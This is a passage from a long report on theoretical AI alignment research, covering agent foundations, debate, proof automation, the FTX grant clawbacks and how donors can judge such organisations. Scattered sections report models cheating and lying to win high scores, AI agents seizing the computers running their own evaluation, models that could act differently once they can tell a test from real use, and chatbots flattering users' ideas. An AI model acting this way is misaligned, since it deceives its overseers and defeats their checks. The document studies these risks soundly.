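The critic also distrusts stories about pure mathematics that later proved useful, because people retell the surprising cases and forget the much larger body of mathematics that never found a practical use. A defender of Altair replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few successes as important as Turing's could outweigh many failures. The critic answered that a failed experiment at least rules out a mistaken idea, while a theorist who cannot think of any relevant experiment might prove theorems for years without learning that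 they describe the wrong thing.

Valid proofs are enough if agent foundations is only mathematics, but a science of real agents also needs tests. A good place to start, as the critic suggests, is to work out in what respects people and AI models behave like agents with consistent goals. Researchers could test an answer now and use it to see where the rest of the theory applies.

One early contributor, whom the paper on cooperation by Löb's theorem cites for its main result, sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI now being developed. This person calls agent foundations an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and leaves others to decide whether it deserves funding.

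Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, is more hopeful. He points out that before Newton, few people could have imagined that such simple laws governed motion, so a subject can look messy only because nobody understands it yet. Ngo accepts that some subjects stay messy, and once warned that theorists in a field like sociology could spend years on ever more elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Both points are sound, but neither shows whether intelligence is more like physics or sociology.

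### Is there enough time?

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, complained that almost nobody was seriously trying to solve alignment. He counted about 300 alignment researchers against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and wrote that many of the 300 were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". He was sceptical of MIRI's decision theory and ARC's search for mathematical explanations because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, and often from crude tricks. He expected alignment to progress the same way.

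Aschenbrenner wasn't satisfied with the experimenters either. He expected training on people's ratings to fail once people could no longer judge the answers, and thought that improvising as models improved should be a fallback rather than the main plan. He wanted researchers to think about which methods might still work on superhuman systems and then test those methods on current systems. His complaint therefore applies most strongly to theory that is never tested, and less to ARC's recent work, which makes measurable predictions about networks, though so far mostly about random networks.

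MIRI's own verdicts are also discouraging. In 2020 its leaders concluded that the undisclosed research they had begun a few years earlier had largely failed, meaning that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This did not apply to agent foundations research, which continued at MIRI. In 2024 MIRI judged that alignment research of any kind was very unlikely to succeed in time.

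These statements are credible because MIRI had a strong incentive to believe in its own research. But MIRI does not expect experimental methods to be ready in time either. If the world halted the development of superhuman AI, as MIRI's leaders want, the research it gave up for lack of time might become worthwhile again.

The history of science suggests that theory may take too long to help with the AI systems now being built. One forum writer compares agent foundations to the playful mathematics that led, over a very long time, to calculus, which rocket engineers need to work out fuel and trajectories. Turing's theory was put to use much faster, but even it preceded the first general-purpose electronic computers by about a decade. In the 2026 lectures he published with Wiblin, Christiano sees a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years.

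### What experiments cannot establish

Dewey thought it would be better to train AI systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of, than to pursue agent foundations. He relied on Christiano's argument that such a system would not need a perfect understanding of human wishes. Even a vague understanding would include the fact that its user does not want to be killed. A fairly good one would lead the system to ask the user what to do, and the answers would correct its remaining mistakes. A commenter suspected that this approach looked better than MIRI's partly because far fewer people had criticised it.

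Events have partly supported Dewey. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that language models come to understand human values "fairly innately" because they learn from human writing. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives the properties of language models as a main reason to be less worried now than five years ago. It still guesses that only 10–20% of the work is done and that it will not be finished in time.

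A model can understand what people want without pursuing it. Christiano now says that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He does not think anyone can yet rely on any of the proposed remedies.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* treats recent experiments of this kind as vindicating theorists, who had warned of such behaviour before anyone could observe it. But those warnings were informal arguments about goals and incentives, and did not depend on logical induction, functional decision theory or the other formal results that came later.

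Dewey also predicted that if missing theory was a serious danger, earlier systems would probably fail in ways that revealed it. Serious failures have since occurred. In 2026 a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation, in what is known as the Hugging Face hack. Christiano says it developed almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim for complete control. He explains such behaviour by what training rewards. This is a strong reason for more alignment research, but it does not show that the missing piece is a theory of ideal agents.

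Dewey made one exception to his prediction. A system might behave well until it became capable enough to succeed by behaving badly, and experiments on weaker systems would not reveal the problem. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 0.3%. That figure does not apply to a stronger model, or to one that can tell a test from real use.

Ngo raised this problem with the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising systems that are hard for people to judge. The team's head had described a plan to develop AI in successive generations, and one of its conditions was that no generation takes over. Ngo replied that nobody can measure how close each generation comes to a takeover, so the plan could seem to work until it failed. He compared the developers to a British governor in India who was heavily outnumbered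 and could keep control only while the population remained divided.

Theorists hope to close this gap by reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Gillen observes that most engineers can do this. A bridge designer can calculate whether a new bridge will hold before anyone drives across it. Gillen wants AI designers to reason as precisely about a system that has learned a great deal, changed itself and met other agents. But bridge designers can trust their equations only after generations of tests on real materials and structures.

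### Theory for systems that already exist

According to Ngo's essay *What just happened?*, both MIRI and Christiano treated an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build safe AI from scratch, so theory seemed to have little purpose once deep learning began to succeed. Ngo thinks they overlooked that a theory of agency could also help to align powerful networks that companies might build without understanding them. This is why he is now enthusiastic about agent foundations.

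Better concepts could also improve experiments. Suppose a model lies only when it expects a lie to earn a higher score. One researcher might say its goal is to deceive people, and another that its goal is to score well and the deception is a side effect. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how the model would behave once the scoring stopped. With a good definition of a goal, they would know which test to run next.

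Resolution gives an example of theory that starts from the training process. In debate, a proposed safety method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges them. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy when both sides play perfectly. The proof would be useless if ordinary training never led the systems to play that way, so researchers also need a theory of which strategies training can reach.

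Resolution plans to prove that certain training methods are very likely to produce safe behaviour if their designers use enough data and time, and if some simplifying assumptions hold. It does not expect to prove that neural networks are safe, but it would try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. This plan answers Dewey's objection better than MIRI's did, because it begins with systems that learn. But a system that breaks the assumptions slightly falls outside the guarantee, and may lose all of its protection or almost none.

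Ngo also argues that the empirical approach did harm. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped develop training on people's ratings, which he believes made ChatGPT usable, and ChatGPT's success then brought billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano disputes that the method mattered so much. Abstract theory has been less useful to companies, so it has probably done less to speed them up.

That advantage might disappear if the theory succeeded. A commenter pointed out that a real advance in understanding minds should also help people build more capable ones. Ngo expects such an advance to help alignment much more, but admitted he still had to explain why.

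### Is it cheap insurance?

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who introduced Christiano's lectures, calls ARC's research a "theoretical backup plan" in case today's methods fail completely. Suppose the main methods have a 30% chance of failing, and theory has a 2% chance of preventing disaster when they do. Theory then lowers the overall risk by 0.6 percentage points, a large benefit when the disaster could kill billions of people. It would not lower the risk at all if it could succeed only when the main methods also worked. The sudden arrival of superhuman AI, for example, would probably make both fail.

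Dewey accepted a version of this argument. He wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of MIRI's research because few other funders would and people he respected were much more optimistic about it than he was. He thought he should give their view more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

But he thought MIRI was already about the right size. He expected most of the benefit of his grants to come from bringing more machine learning researchers into AI safety, and agent foundations had attracted few of them. Resolution's $160 million grant is a large bet, even though only part of it pays for theory. To justify it, supporters need a reason to expect much faster progress than MIRI made.

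### Can AI speed up the theory?

Resolution thinks theory matters now because AI can automate research. AI systems can generate far more research than people have time to read, which makes it hard to tell real progress from apparent progress. Resolution thinks theory makes this easier, and claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, rather than only the cases that someone tries in an experiment. A computer can also check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

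AI systems can produce proofs. Resolution cites the recent disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. An AI system improved the result twice, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted the final version.

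People had already stated both conjectures precisely. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. A proof checker such as Lean cannot supply that judgement. Suppose a theorist defines a safe system as one whose actions its supervisor always approves, and an AI system proves that a certain design meets the definition. Lean could confirm every step of the proof even if the design won approval by deceiving the supervisor.

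Resolution plans to use both proofs and experiments to filter out bad results. How well this works depends on whether the two methods miss the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 10 are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good results and 10% of the bad ones. That leaves 9 good results and 99 bad ones. If a second check is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 8 good results and 10 bad ones remain. But if 50 of the 99 bad results rest on a wrong definition that neither check can detect, about 55 bad results remain alongside the 8 good ones, so only about one in eight is good.

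Automation should therefore help most with problems already stated in mathematical terms. For example, ARC's research has produced conjectures in complexity theory (the study of how much computing a problem requires) that other mathematicians or their AI systems could try to settle. Automation should help least with questions such as what a goal is, where most of the work is finding the right definition.

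Resolution's founders are less confident than their slogan suggests. They expect their proofs to be about simplified models, so an experiment could always add to what a proof shows. They are also not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest, because some mistakes of judgement are very hard to catch.

Gillen is unsure how much AI will speed up the work of Resolution's agent foundations team. He also doubts that this work will help much if superhuman AI comes soon, though he says the same of most AI safety research. His doubt counts heavily against funding the work as an emergency measure. It matters less for Resolution's work on debate and on how networks learn, which starts closer to existing systems.

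Automation could also make AI more dangerous. Ngo respects Resolution's search for deep theories of intelligence, but he fears that an AI system able to do alignment research would be almost the same as one able to make AI more powerful. (Resolution had offered him a job and withdrew the offer because of his public political views, but he says he raised the concern during the interviews.) Gillen had a similar worry before he joined. His best guess is that Resolution will use the abilities that AI systems already have and avoid research that might improve them in general.

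### What evidence would favour each side?

Dewey said the evidence most likely to change his mind about agent foundations would be a formal account of ideal reasoning that helped someone understand or repair a real AI system. Theory about neural networks has come closer to doing this. Simplex, for instance, predicted a complicated shape inside small networks before anyone had looked for it. But Resolution's founders admit that such results have yet to influence the most advanced models.

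Agent foundations researchers could try a similar test now. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which two minds must share certain concepts. Researchers could choose data that approximately meet those conditions, train several different networks on it and state in advance which concepts should match. A match would suggest that the theory applies to trained systems. If the networks shared none of those concepts, the theorem would still be true, but it would be hard to argue that it describes the AI systems people build.

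The behaviour of new models will also provide evidence. The sceptics' case will be stronger if developers can predict where their methods will fail and make repairs that still hold in much more capable models. If the same failures keep returning in new forms, that will support the theorists, especially if a theory predicts those forms. The cheating that Christiano describes already looks a little like this, although better training may yet stop it.

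The number of theorems Resolution produces will be weak evidence of whether automated theory works. Better evidence would be an AI-proposed definition that independent experts adopt and that leads to a correct prediction about a real model. Resolution could also test its checks by planting results that follow correctly from subtly wrong definitions and counting how many its researchers catch. This test would take months rather than years and would show whether the organisation can recognise the mistakes its founders consider hardest to find.

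## Is there evidence of fraud or of pseudo-research?

No court, regulator or established news outlet is known to have found that a theoretical alignment organisation defrauded its donors. Two documented crimes are connected with the field. A contractor stole from the Singularity Institute in 2009, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded alignment researchers in 2022 while its founder was defrauding customers. Pseudo-research is harder to establish, because the evidence is often just one reader's opinion of someone else's mathematics.

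### What counts as fraud

Fraud at a research charity means knowingly telling donors something false to get or keep their money. Suppose a charity promises three papers and delivers none. If its files are full of failed proofs, the researchers probably tried and failed. It would be fraud, however, for the director to assure donors that the papers were nearly finished while telling a colleague that there would be none.

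Donors can also lose money without being defrauded by the organisation they fund. If an employee steals from a charity, the charity is the victim. A director who loses track of spending may only be incompetent. A researcher who sincerely believes in a worthless theory is deceived along with the donors, so penalties for lying would not deter them.

For comparison, NSF OIG (2021), the watchdog of the US National Science Foundation, describes an employee who gave the foundation false financial disclosures. He pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received six months of home detention, two years of probation and a $100,000 fine. The foundation also barred him and a non-profit organisation from its funding for ten years. Nothing comparable is on record for a theoretical alignment group, but this is only moderately reassuring because these groups are small and few outsiders examine them closely.

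### The theft of 2009

In its tax return for 2009, the Singularity Institute disclosed the theft of $118,803. It blamed a contractor and had sued to recover the money. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, had already emailed supporters about the theft that December. An early police report of an arrest put the loss at $51,000.

The theft used up the institute's surplus for the year. It was a serious failure of financial control, as Karnofsky later argued, but the institute was the victim and reported the loss itself.

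*SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the institute's tax returns since 2002, found other, apparently innocent irregularities. The 2006 return showed that the institute began the year with $95,105, but the previous return implied $165,284. The gap was close to the $72,000 the institute had estimated for one set of expenses in 2005, so someone had probably left those expenses out of a calculation. Later returns showed the expected balances, and no money was missing.

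Yudkowsky's pay also seemed high in 2009, at about $95,000. He said the payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary early, so it counted towards 2009. If so, his reported pay for 2010 should be a month short, which anyone could check.

The examiner, who had not given to the institute before, ended up deciding to donate more than first planned. But tax returns show only where money went, and the examiner still wanted to know how donors would verify the value of the institute's main research.

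### FTX's grants to alignment researchers

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for work on AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for research on alignment theory with students and collaborators, and $1.25 million to ARC. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* gives a later total of $30 million earmarked for AI safety, of which these two grants made up about 9%.

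FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that it would probably not pay the grants it had promised. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the effect on Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding, and he left the next day.

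A court sentenced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison in March 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors had accused him of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund. This was fraud by a donor, and the researchers he funded were not on trial.

Some people had worried about depending on Bankman-Fried. Much of his money went to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. On 31 August 2022 a pseudonymous critic argued that the movement had an incentive to protect his reputation. The critic warned that a scandal involving him would damage the movement too, and complained that it had few safeguards against conflicts of interest. These concerns gave recipients good reason to be careful, but the critic did not accuse FTX of stealing from its customers.

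### Recovering the money

When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its administrators can sometimes demand the return of earlier payments (a "clawback") to share among creditors. Howcroft reports that payments FTX made in the 90 days before its bankruptcy, meaning since mid-August 2022, were at risk. Some claims can reach back further. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received its money to return it by the end of the month and warned that it might sue those who refused.

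ARC had already decided to give its grant back. *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that ARC believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law did not require repayment. ARC had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to replace the money, so it set the full sum aside. It said it might reconsider if FTX's customers and creditors unexpectedly recovered everything. In 2024 FTX announced that nearly all customers would get back what it owed them. ARC returned the grant that year anyway, after deducting legal and administrative costs.

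Other recipients reached different settlements:

- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on large-scale risks, returned all its FTX money.
- Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that hosted many effective altruism projects, paid about $26.8 million. This equalled everything they had received from FTX in 2022.
- GiveWell had passed on $1.5 million of FTX money, which it had received through another charity. The administrators asked each charity to repay half, less costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024.

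Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, received about $4 million from FTX and spent nearly all of it on the work FTX had agreed to support. It offered to settle for a large share of its remaining assets, but FTX refused and sued. Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy for money to help it settle, but did not get it. Lightcone says the lawsuit was over by December 2024. An organisation can spend a grant honestly and still face a large claim years later because of its donor's conduct.

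The administrators had less reason to pursue small grants. A reader of *habryka's quick takes*, a forum thread, found court papers stating that suing many of the smaller recipients would have cost more than it was worth. At $1,000 an hour, 33 hours of a lawyer's time would cost as much as a $33,000 grant.

*FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, by Aceso Under Glass, describes a blogger who had spent about four-fifths of their FTX money before the collapse and wanted to give the rest to the bankruptcy administrators. The blogger argued that people had a strong duty to return unspent money if they could do so without much hardship, but not if they would suffer badly.

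The administrators also looked into the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit outside the theoretical field. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that in October 2023 they asked for information about $6.5 million the centre had received. The request was not a finding of wrongdoing.

### Accusations of pseudo-research

A reader commenting on one of thezvi's guides for donors criticised a theoretical group that the guide recommended. The reader had followed the group closely, expecting to learn something important, but decided that its members were "extremely confused about basic math" and did not know, for example, what an expected value was. An expected value is an average weighted by probability, and a group that did not understand it could hardly do reliable work on how machines should make decisions.

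Two other readers defended the group. One, who hoped to work there, vouched for the people who ran it. The other said it had improved a great deal, and compared its oddities to private notes and customised software, which are hard for others to follow but not necessarily wrong. The critic acknowledged that the criticism was more than a year out of date.

None of them quoted any of the group's mathematics, so their comments cannot justify calling its work empty. A critic could make a useful accusation by identifying a particular formula, explaining what the group claimed it meant and showing why it could not mean that. Even a mistake made in conversation would not prove the group's published results wrong.

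There is better evidence about some of MIRI's older work, which Open Philanthropy's reviewers examined in 2016. They doubted its importance and found gaps in one proof, but they could restate the claims, compare them with existing results and identify the faulty steps. Nobody can do that with a text whose claims are empty, so an error that a specialist can locate is some evidence that a paper is real research.

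Obscure writing is weak evidence for or against pseudo-research. A new theory may be hard to read because its concepts are unfamiliar, or because its author does not have a clear idea. A reader can try to tell which by asking what would be different if the theory were false. If no one, including the author, can answer after a serious attempt, the suspicion of pseudo-research becomes much stronger.

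### AI-written "breakthroughs"

Chatbots have made it easy to produce long texts that look like research. In 2025 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, said that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent, recursive process they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Much of the writing appeared to come from the chatbot.

Many of these people are probably sincere. Someone suggests an idea about how to align AI, and a chatbot praises it and supplies technical terms. The person asks for a mathematical version, and the chatbot adds equations. Each answer builds on the last, so a mistake in the first exchange can survive through hundreds of pages. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which can reward agreement. A person without mathematical training is also unlikely to notice when the equations stop meaning anything.

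LessWrong's moderators published a policy on AI-assisted writing in March 2025. It told users to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to leave out claims they had not checked or did not understand. Moderators review new users' first posts and reject many of them. They list the rejected posts on a public page, so readers can judge whether the moderators are turning away good work.

This policy could exclude good work. If a capable researcher who writes poor English uses a chatbot to improve an essay, a busy moderator could mistake it for an empty one. But letting readers sort through everything would use up the attention of the few people able to check serious work. The policy will also become less effective as chatbots learn to write more like people, because it relies on moderators recognising a chatbot's style, which they can do much faster than they can find a subtle mathematical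 error.

### What proof checkers can and cannot catch

A proof checker such as Lean offers a partial defence, because the author has to write every definition and step in a formal language, and an undefined symbol causes an error. Lean would also have exposed the misapplied bound in MIRI's paper on delayed predictions, because it would have required a proof that the bound applied.

Lean does not know what the words in a theorem are supposed to mean. If someone replaced "aligned" with "purple" throughout a file, the proof would still pass. A theorem can therefore be formally correct and have nothing to do with AI safety, for several reasons:

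- **Its conditions may be impossible to meet.** Suppose a theorem states that any system with properties A, B and C will allow people to switch it off. If no system can have all three, the theorem is true, but so is the opposite theorem, that any such system will resist.
- **Its definitions may cover everything.** An author might define an agent as anything that acts so as to maximise some score. A brick qualifies, because one can invent a score that is highest when an object does exactly what the brick does.
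- **A formula may behave unexpectedly.** Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero. If an author defines a failure rate as failures divided by tests, a system that nobody has tested has a failure rate of zero.

An author can also add the desired conclusion as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, so an attentive reader can catch this trick. A bad definition is harder to notice, because the reader has to compare it with the real problem. If no system can meet all of a theorem's conditions, asking the author for one example that does is sometimes an easy way to expose the mistake.

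Some honest research is not ready for a proof checker. Functional decision theory, for instance, still lacks an account of the impossible suppositions it relies on, a gap Yudkowsky and Soares stated openly. The larger risk is that donors will treat a computer-checked proof as a guarantee that the research is useful. AI systems can now write such proofs, so an author who does not understand a theory may be able to attach a valid theorem to it.

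### What large sums do to a field

In a 2026 forum debate about how quickly OpenAI's foundation should give its money away, one participant argued that donating billions surrounds a donor with "distortions and fraud". They were especially worried about AI safety, where they expected sudden wealth to attract dishonest applicants and a great deal of confused and mediocre research. They offered no evidence for this and admitted that the size of the effect was unclear.

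If the prospect of money attracts more weak applications but no more good ones, a larger share of the projects a grantmaker funds will be weak, even if the grantmaker is no less careful. Suppose a grantmaker approves 80% of good applications and 5% of weak ones. With 50 good applications and 200 weak ones, it funds 40 good projects and 10 weak ones, so 20% of the funded projects are weak. If the number of weak applications rises to 2,000, it funds 100 weak projects alongside the 40 good ones, and the weak share rises to about 71%.

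The Future Fund faced a version of this problem. Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and it funded 4% of them. It also gave over 100 people budgets for regranting and usually approved their choices within 72 hours, after checking mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. Their pay depended partly on how much they gave away, which could encourage them to fund weaker projects. To counter this, the fund also based their pay on the quality of their grants, including whether it later supported the same projects itself.

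In June 2022 the fund reported less apparent waste than it had expected, but thought it was too early to be sure. It said it would probably have made about 80% of the regrants by value even without deferring to the people who recommended them. This is modestly encouraging, but the fund was judging its own decisions only a few months after making them.

Fast grantmaking also had benefits. One person with a regranting budget read a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended a grant so that the student could work on the subject full time. The fund approved it within 24 hours, and the student accepted before he had to answer a law firm's job offer, which he might have taken if the fund had been slower.

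Another participant in the 2026 debate argued more broadly against excessive caution, saying that keeping fraud and waste to 0.1% is over 100 times harder than keeping them below 10%. If a donor gives away $100 million, the stricter standard saves at most $9.9 million. It isn't worth applying if the checks cost more than that, or if they delay projects that would have done more good.

This argument is more convincing for malaria nets than for alignment theory. Charities that fight poverty and disease have established ways to measure results, and the person who made the argument agreed that it is harder to give well in newer areas such as AI safety. A grantmaker who can't recognise waste can't know whether it is 10% or 60%.

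Stricter financial checks would help against fraud but would do little about poor research by sincere people. An auditor can confirm that a charity paid its researchers and that they came to work, but someone else has to judge the research, and the field has few people who can do that well. If large grants produce many more papers without more qualified readers, good work may become harder to find even without fraud.

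## How can a donor judge an organisation of this kind?

Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so many of its staff may soon be choosing charities. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Few of these donors could check a proof about ideal agents, but they can find out whether an organisation has a plan, keeps its promises and manages its money well, and they can pay someone else to check the mathematics.

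The sensible amount of checking depends on the size of the gift. In his 2025 guide for donors on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz advises large donors to do a matching amount of research and small donors to check only as much as is worth their time. A referee's fee of $3,000 is reasonable for a gift of $300,000 but not for one of $500. A small donor can still spend an evening or two asking about the organisation's plan, looking up its past promises and reading its tax return.

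### Write down the path from result to use

A donor can start by listing every step between a theorem and a safer AI system. For Resolution's work on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, the list might be:

1. Theorists prove that honesty is the best strategy when both systems play perfectly.
2. Other theorists show that ordinary training leads systems to play in roughly that way.
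3. Experimenters find the same behaviour in real models.
4. A company uses debate to train its most capable model, even if a cheaper method is available.

The donor then asks the director to correct the list, say which step is most doubtful, and describe a result that would make the staff abandon the approach. A good answer to the last question is a result that could occur within a year or two.

A donor can look for missing steps between the research and its use, and for research that has no obvious user. Mowshowitz supports agent foundations, but in the thezvi guide he worries about people "doing decision theory into the void", with nobody reading their papers or acting differently because of them.

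The exercise can't show that any step will work. A persuasive director can describe a convincing path for a worthless theory, and a chatbot can write one in seconds. But an honest mathematician may have no path to offer, because people often find uses for basic research only later. The lack of a path should count heavily against an organisation that wants $10 million to make AI safe within a few years, but much less against one person who wants a year's salary to work on a deep problem.

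### Have an outsider test one paper

The best paper to test is one that supports an early step on the path, since the later steps depend on that step. An organisation will pick its strongest paper if it makes the choice, but if the donor chooses, the staff may complain that the paper was minor, as MIRI did in 2016. A fair compromise is for the organisation to nominate three papers and the donor to pick one.

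Donors should read at least the introduction and main example of a paper themselves, then write its central claim in ordinary words and ask the researchers whether their version is accurate. It is a warning sign if several attempts fail and the researchers can't supply a plain version either.

Next, the donor pays a specialist who has no ties to the organisation or its main funders. The specialist restates the claim, examines the step most likely to fail, and explains what a reader learns from the result. Someone who knows current AI systems should judge whether the result matters for safety. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review divided the work similarly and is still the best public model.

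A computer check of a proof can't replace the specialist's explanation. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced it with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and only the proof checker Lean has validated it. The mathematician Terence Tao appreciated the progress but said, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Such a proof would still settle whether the hypothesis is true. But alignment theorists usually hope to understand goals or neural networks better, so a correct proof that taught nobody anything would often be a failure for them.

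A careful check of one paper can find an error or an empty claim, but the organisation's other papers may be better or worse.

### What a favourable report is worth

Suppose 1,000 organisations apply to a donor and 10% of them are sound, meaning their results are correct and could help in the way they claim. A referee judges sound and unsound applicants correctly 80% of the time. The referee approves 80 of the 100 sound applicants, but also 180 of the 900 unsound ones. Of the 260 approved, about 31% are sound.

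A second referee who is just as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes approves 64 of the 80 sound applicants the first approved and 36 of the 180 unsound ones. An applicant with two favourable reports then has a 64% chance of being sound. If the referees disagree, the chance is 10%, the same as before either report.

Referees who belong to the same social circle are less useful. They may have learned the subject from the same essays and share mistaken assumptions, or one may have heard the other's opinion before writing. If the second referee repeats the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half, two favourable reports raise the chance to only 40%.

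| Evidence | Sound applicants left | Unsound applicants left | Chance that one is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One favourable report | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Two, when the second repeats the first half the time | 72 | 108 | 40% |

The 80% figure is probably too high for judgements about usefulness. If referees are right only 60% of the time, two independent favourable reports raise the chance from 10% to 20%.

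The endorsements behind a public recommendation are often not independent. The thezvi guide gives Timaeus its highest confidence rating and cites high praise from Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. Hubinger also advised Timaeus, and all three have long been part of the same research community. Their opinions are useful because they understand the work, but a donor shouldn't count them as three independent reports.

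Mowshowitz writes in the thezvi guide that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable" in reaching his verdicts. He says he is not very good at evaluating papers directly, and he recommends Kosoy's organisation, CORAL, although he decided not to take the time to study her theory. His heuristics include judging researchers by their earlier work and relying on the opinions of people he trusts, so a donor who relies on the guide is partly relying on those people.

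The guide is also becoming outdated. For example, it lists Timaeus as a separate organisation, but Timaeus has since merged with Resolution. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Giving Tuesday* that he did not have time to update the guide.

### Compare past plans with what the staff delivered

Old fundraising appeals and grant announcements are the best places to find an organisation's past promises, because organisations publish plans when they ask for money. A donor can list the promises that had a date or a clear outcome and sort them into three groups: those the staff kept, those they dropped with a public explanation, and those they stopped mentioning.

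A change of plan can be a good sign in research if the organisation explains it. ARIA's programme director cancelled an £18 million competition and set out why he no longer believed in it. Silence is more worrying. Orthogonal's last clear public activity was in 2023, but the thezvi guide still gave it the highest confidence rating in 2025, although Mowshowitz mentioned that his sources had become less enthusiastic. A donor considering Orthogonal should ask what its staff have done since 2023 before reading any of its mathematics.

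A new organisation has no record, but a donor can save its forecasts and check them later. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* quotes the Mathematical AI Safety Institute's aim of hiring 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and expanding to between 30 and 100 for September of that year. Comparing those targets with actual hiring will show whether the institute can recruit, but not whether its mathematicians do useful work.

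Comparing what organisations promised with what they delivered favours cautious organisations over ambitious ones. A group that promises two workshops and a report will probably deliver them, but one that tries to define what a goal is may be the better choice even if it fails for years. Donors should therefore ask what the staff learned from each failure. If a failed attempt ruled out an idea, the researchers should be able to name it and explain why it did not work.

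### Read the tax filings and work out the reserves

Most charities in the United States file an annual tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read online. It lists the charity's income, spending and assets, the pay of its directors and best-paid staff, and its business dealings with insiders. The charity must also disclose any large theft, as the Singularity Institute did in its return for 2009. A project under a fiscal sponsor does not file its own return, so the donor has to ask for a budget.

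A donor can compare an organisation's reserves with its planned spending, as Larks did for MIRI. Savings that would last 18 months at the current rate of spending would last only about nine if the organisation doubled its spending. A donor has reason to ask an organisation with large reserves why it needs more money, but the reserves are not a reason to refuse. In the thezvi guide, Mowshowitz warns against giving only to organisations that would otherwise have to close or drop a key project, because this rewards those that put their best work at risk and punishes those that save.

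Having several funders protects an organisation less if their money all depends on the AI industry. A group might receive grants from Coefficient Giving and SFF, along with gifts from Anthropic employees. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and SFF respectively, both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, all three sources could shrink together. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude had estimated 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher.

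Another person suggested to Chen that funding would be worth much less after such a crash, presumably because dangerous AI would be further away. That may be true of emergency measures, but slow theoretical research would be more likely to be ready in time, so it would be a bad moment for theorists to lose their salaries. An organisation that depends on AI wealth therefore has a good reason to keep more than a year's spending in reserve.

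Tax returns can reveal unusual pay, rapid growth or missing money, but not whether the research is any good. They often appear a year or more after the spending they cover, so for a fast-growing organisation the current budget is more useful than the latest return.

### Ask who declined to fund it, and why

If an organisation still needs money, one or more funders have probably turned it down. Mowshowitz calls this danger adverse selection in the thezvi guide. He argues that the opportunities anyone can recognise as excellent probably have funding already, so any that remain are ones other people chose not to fund fully. A donor who does not know why may repeat a mistake that better-informed people avoided.

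The donor should ask for a list of the funders that the organisation approached in the past two years, and for permission to contact them. Their reasons call for different responses:

- **They doubted the research.** The donor should ask which claim they doubted and send it to a referee.
- **They distrusted the management.** This is the most serious answer, because a good theorem does not make up for a careless director.
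- **The project was outside their remit, or too small for them.** This counts for almost nothing against it.
- **They could not understand it.** This may be an opportunity for a donor who can.

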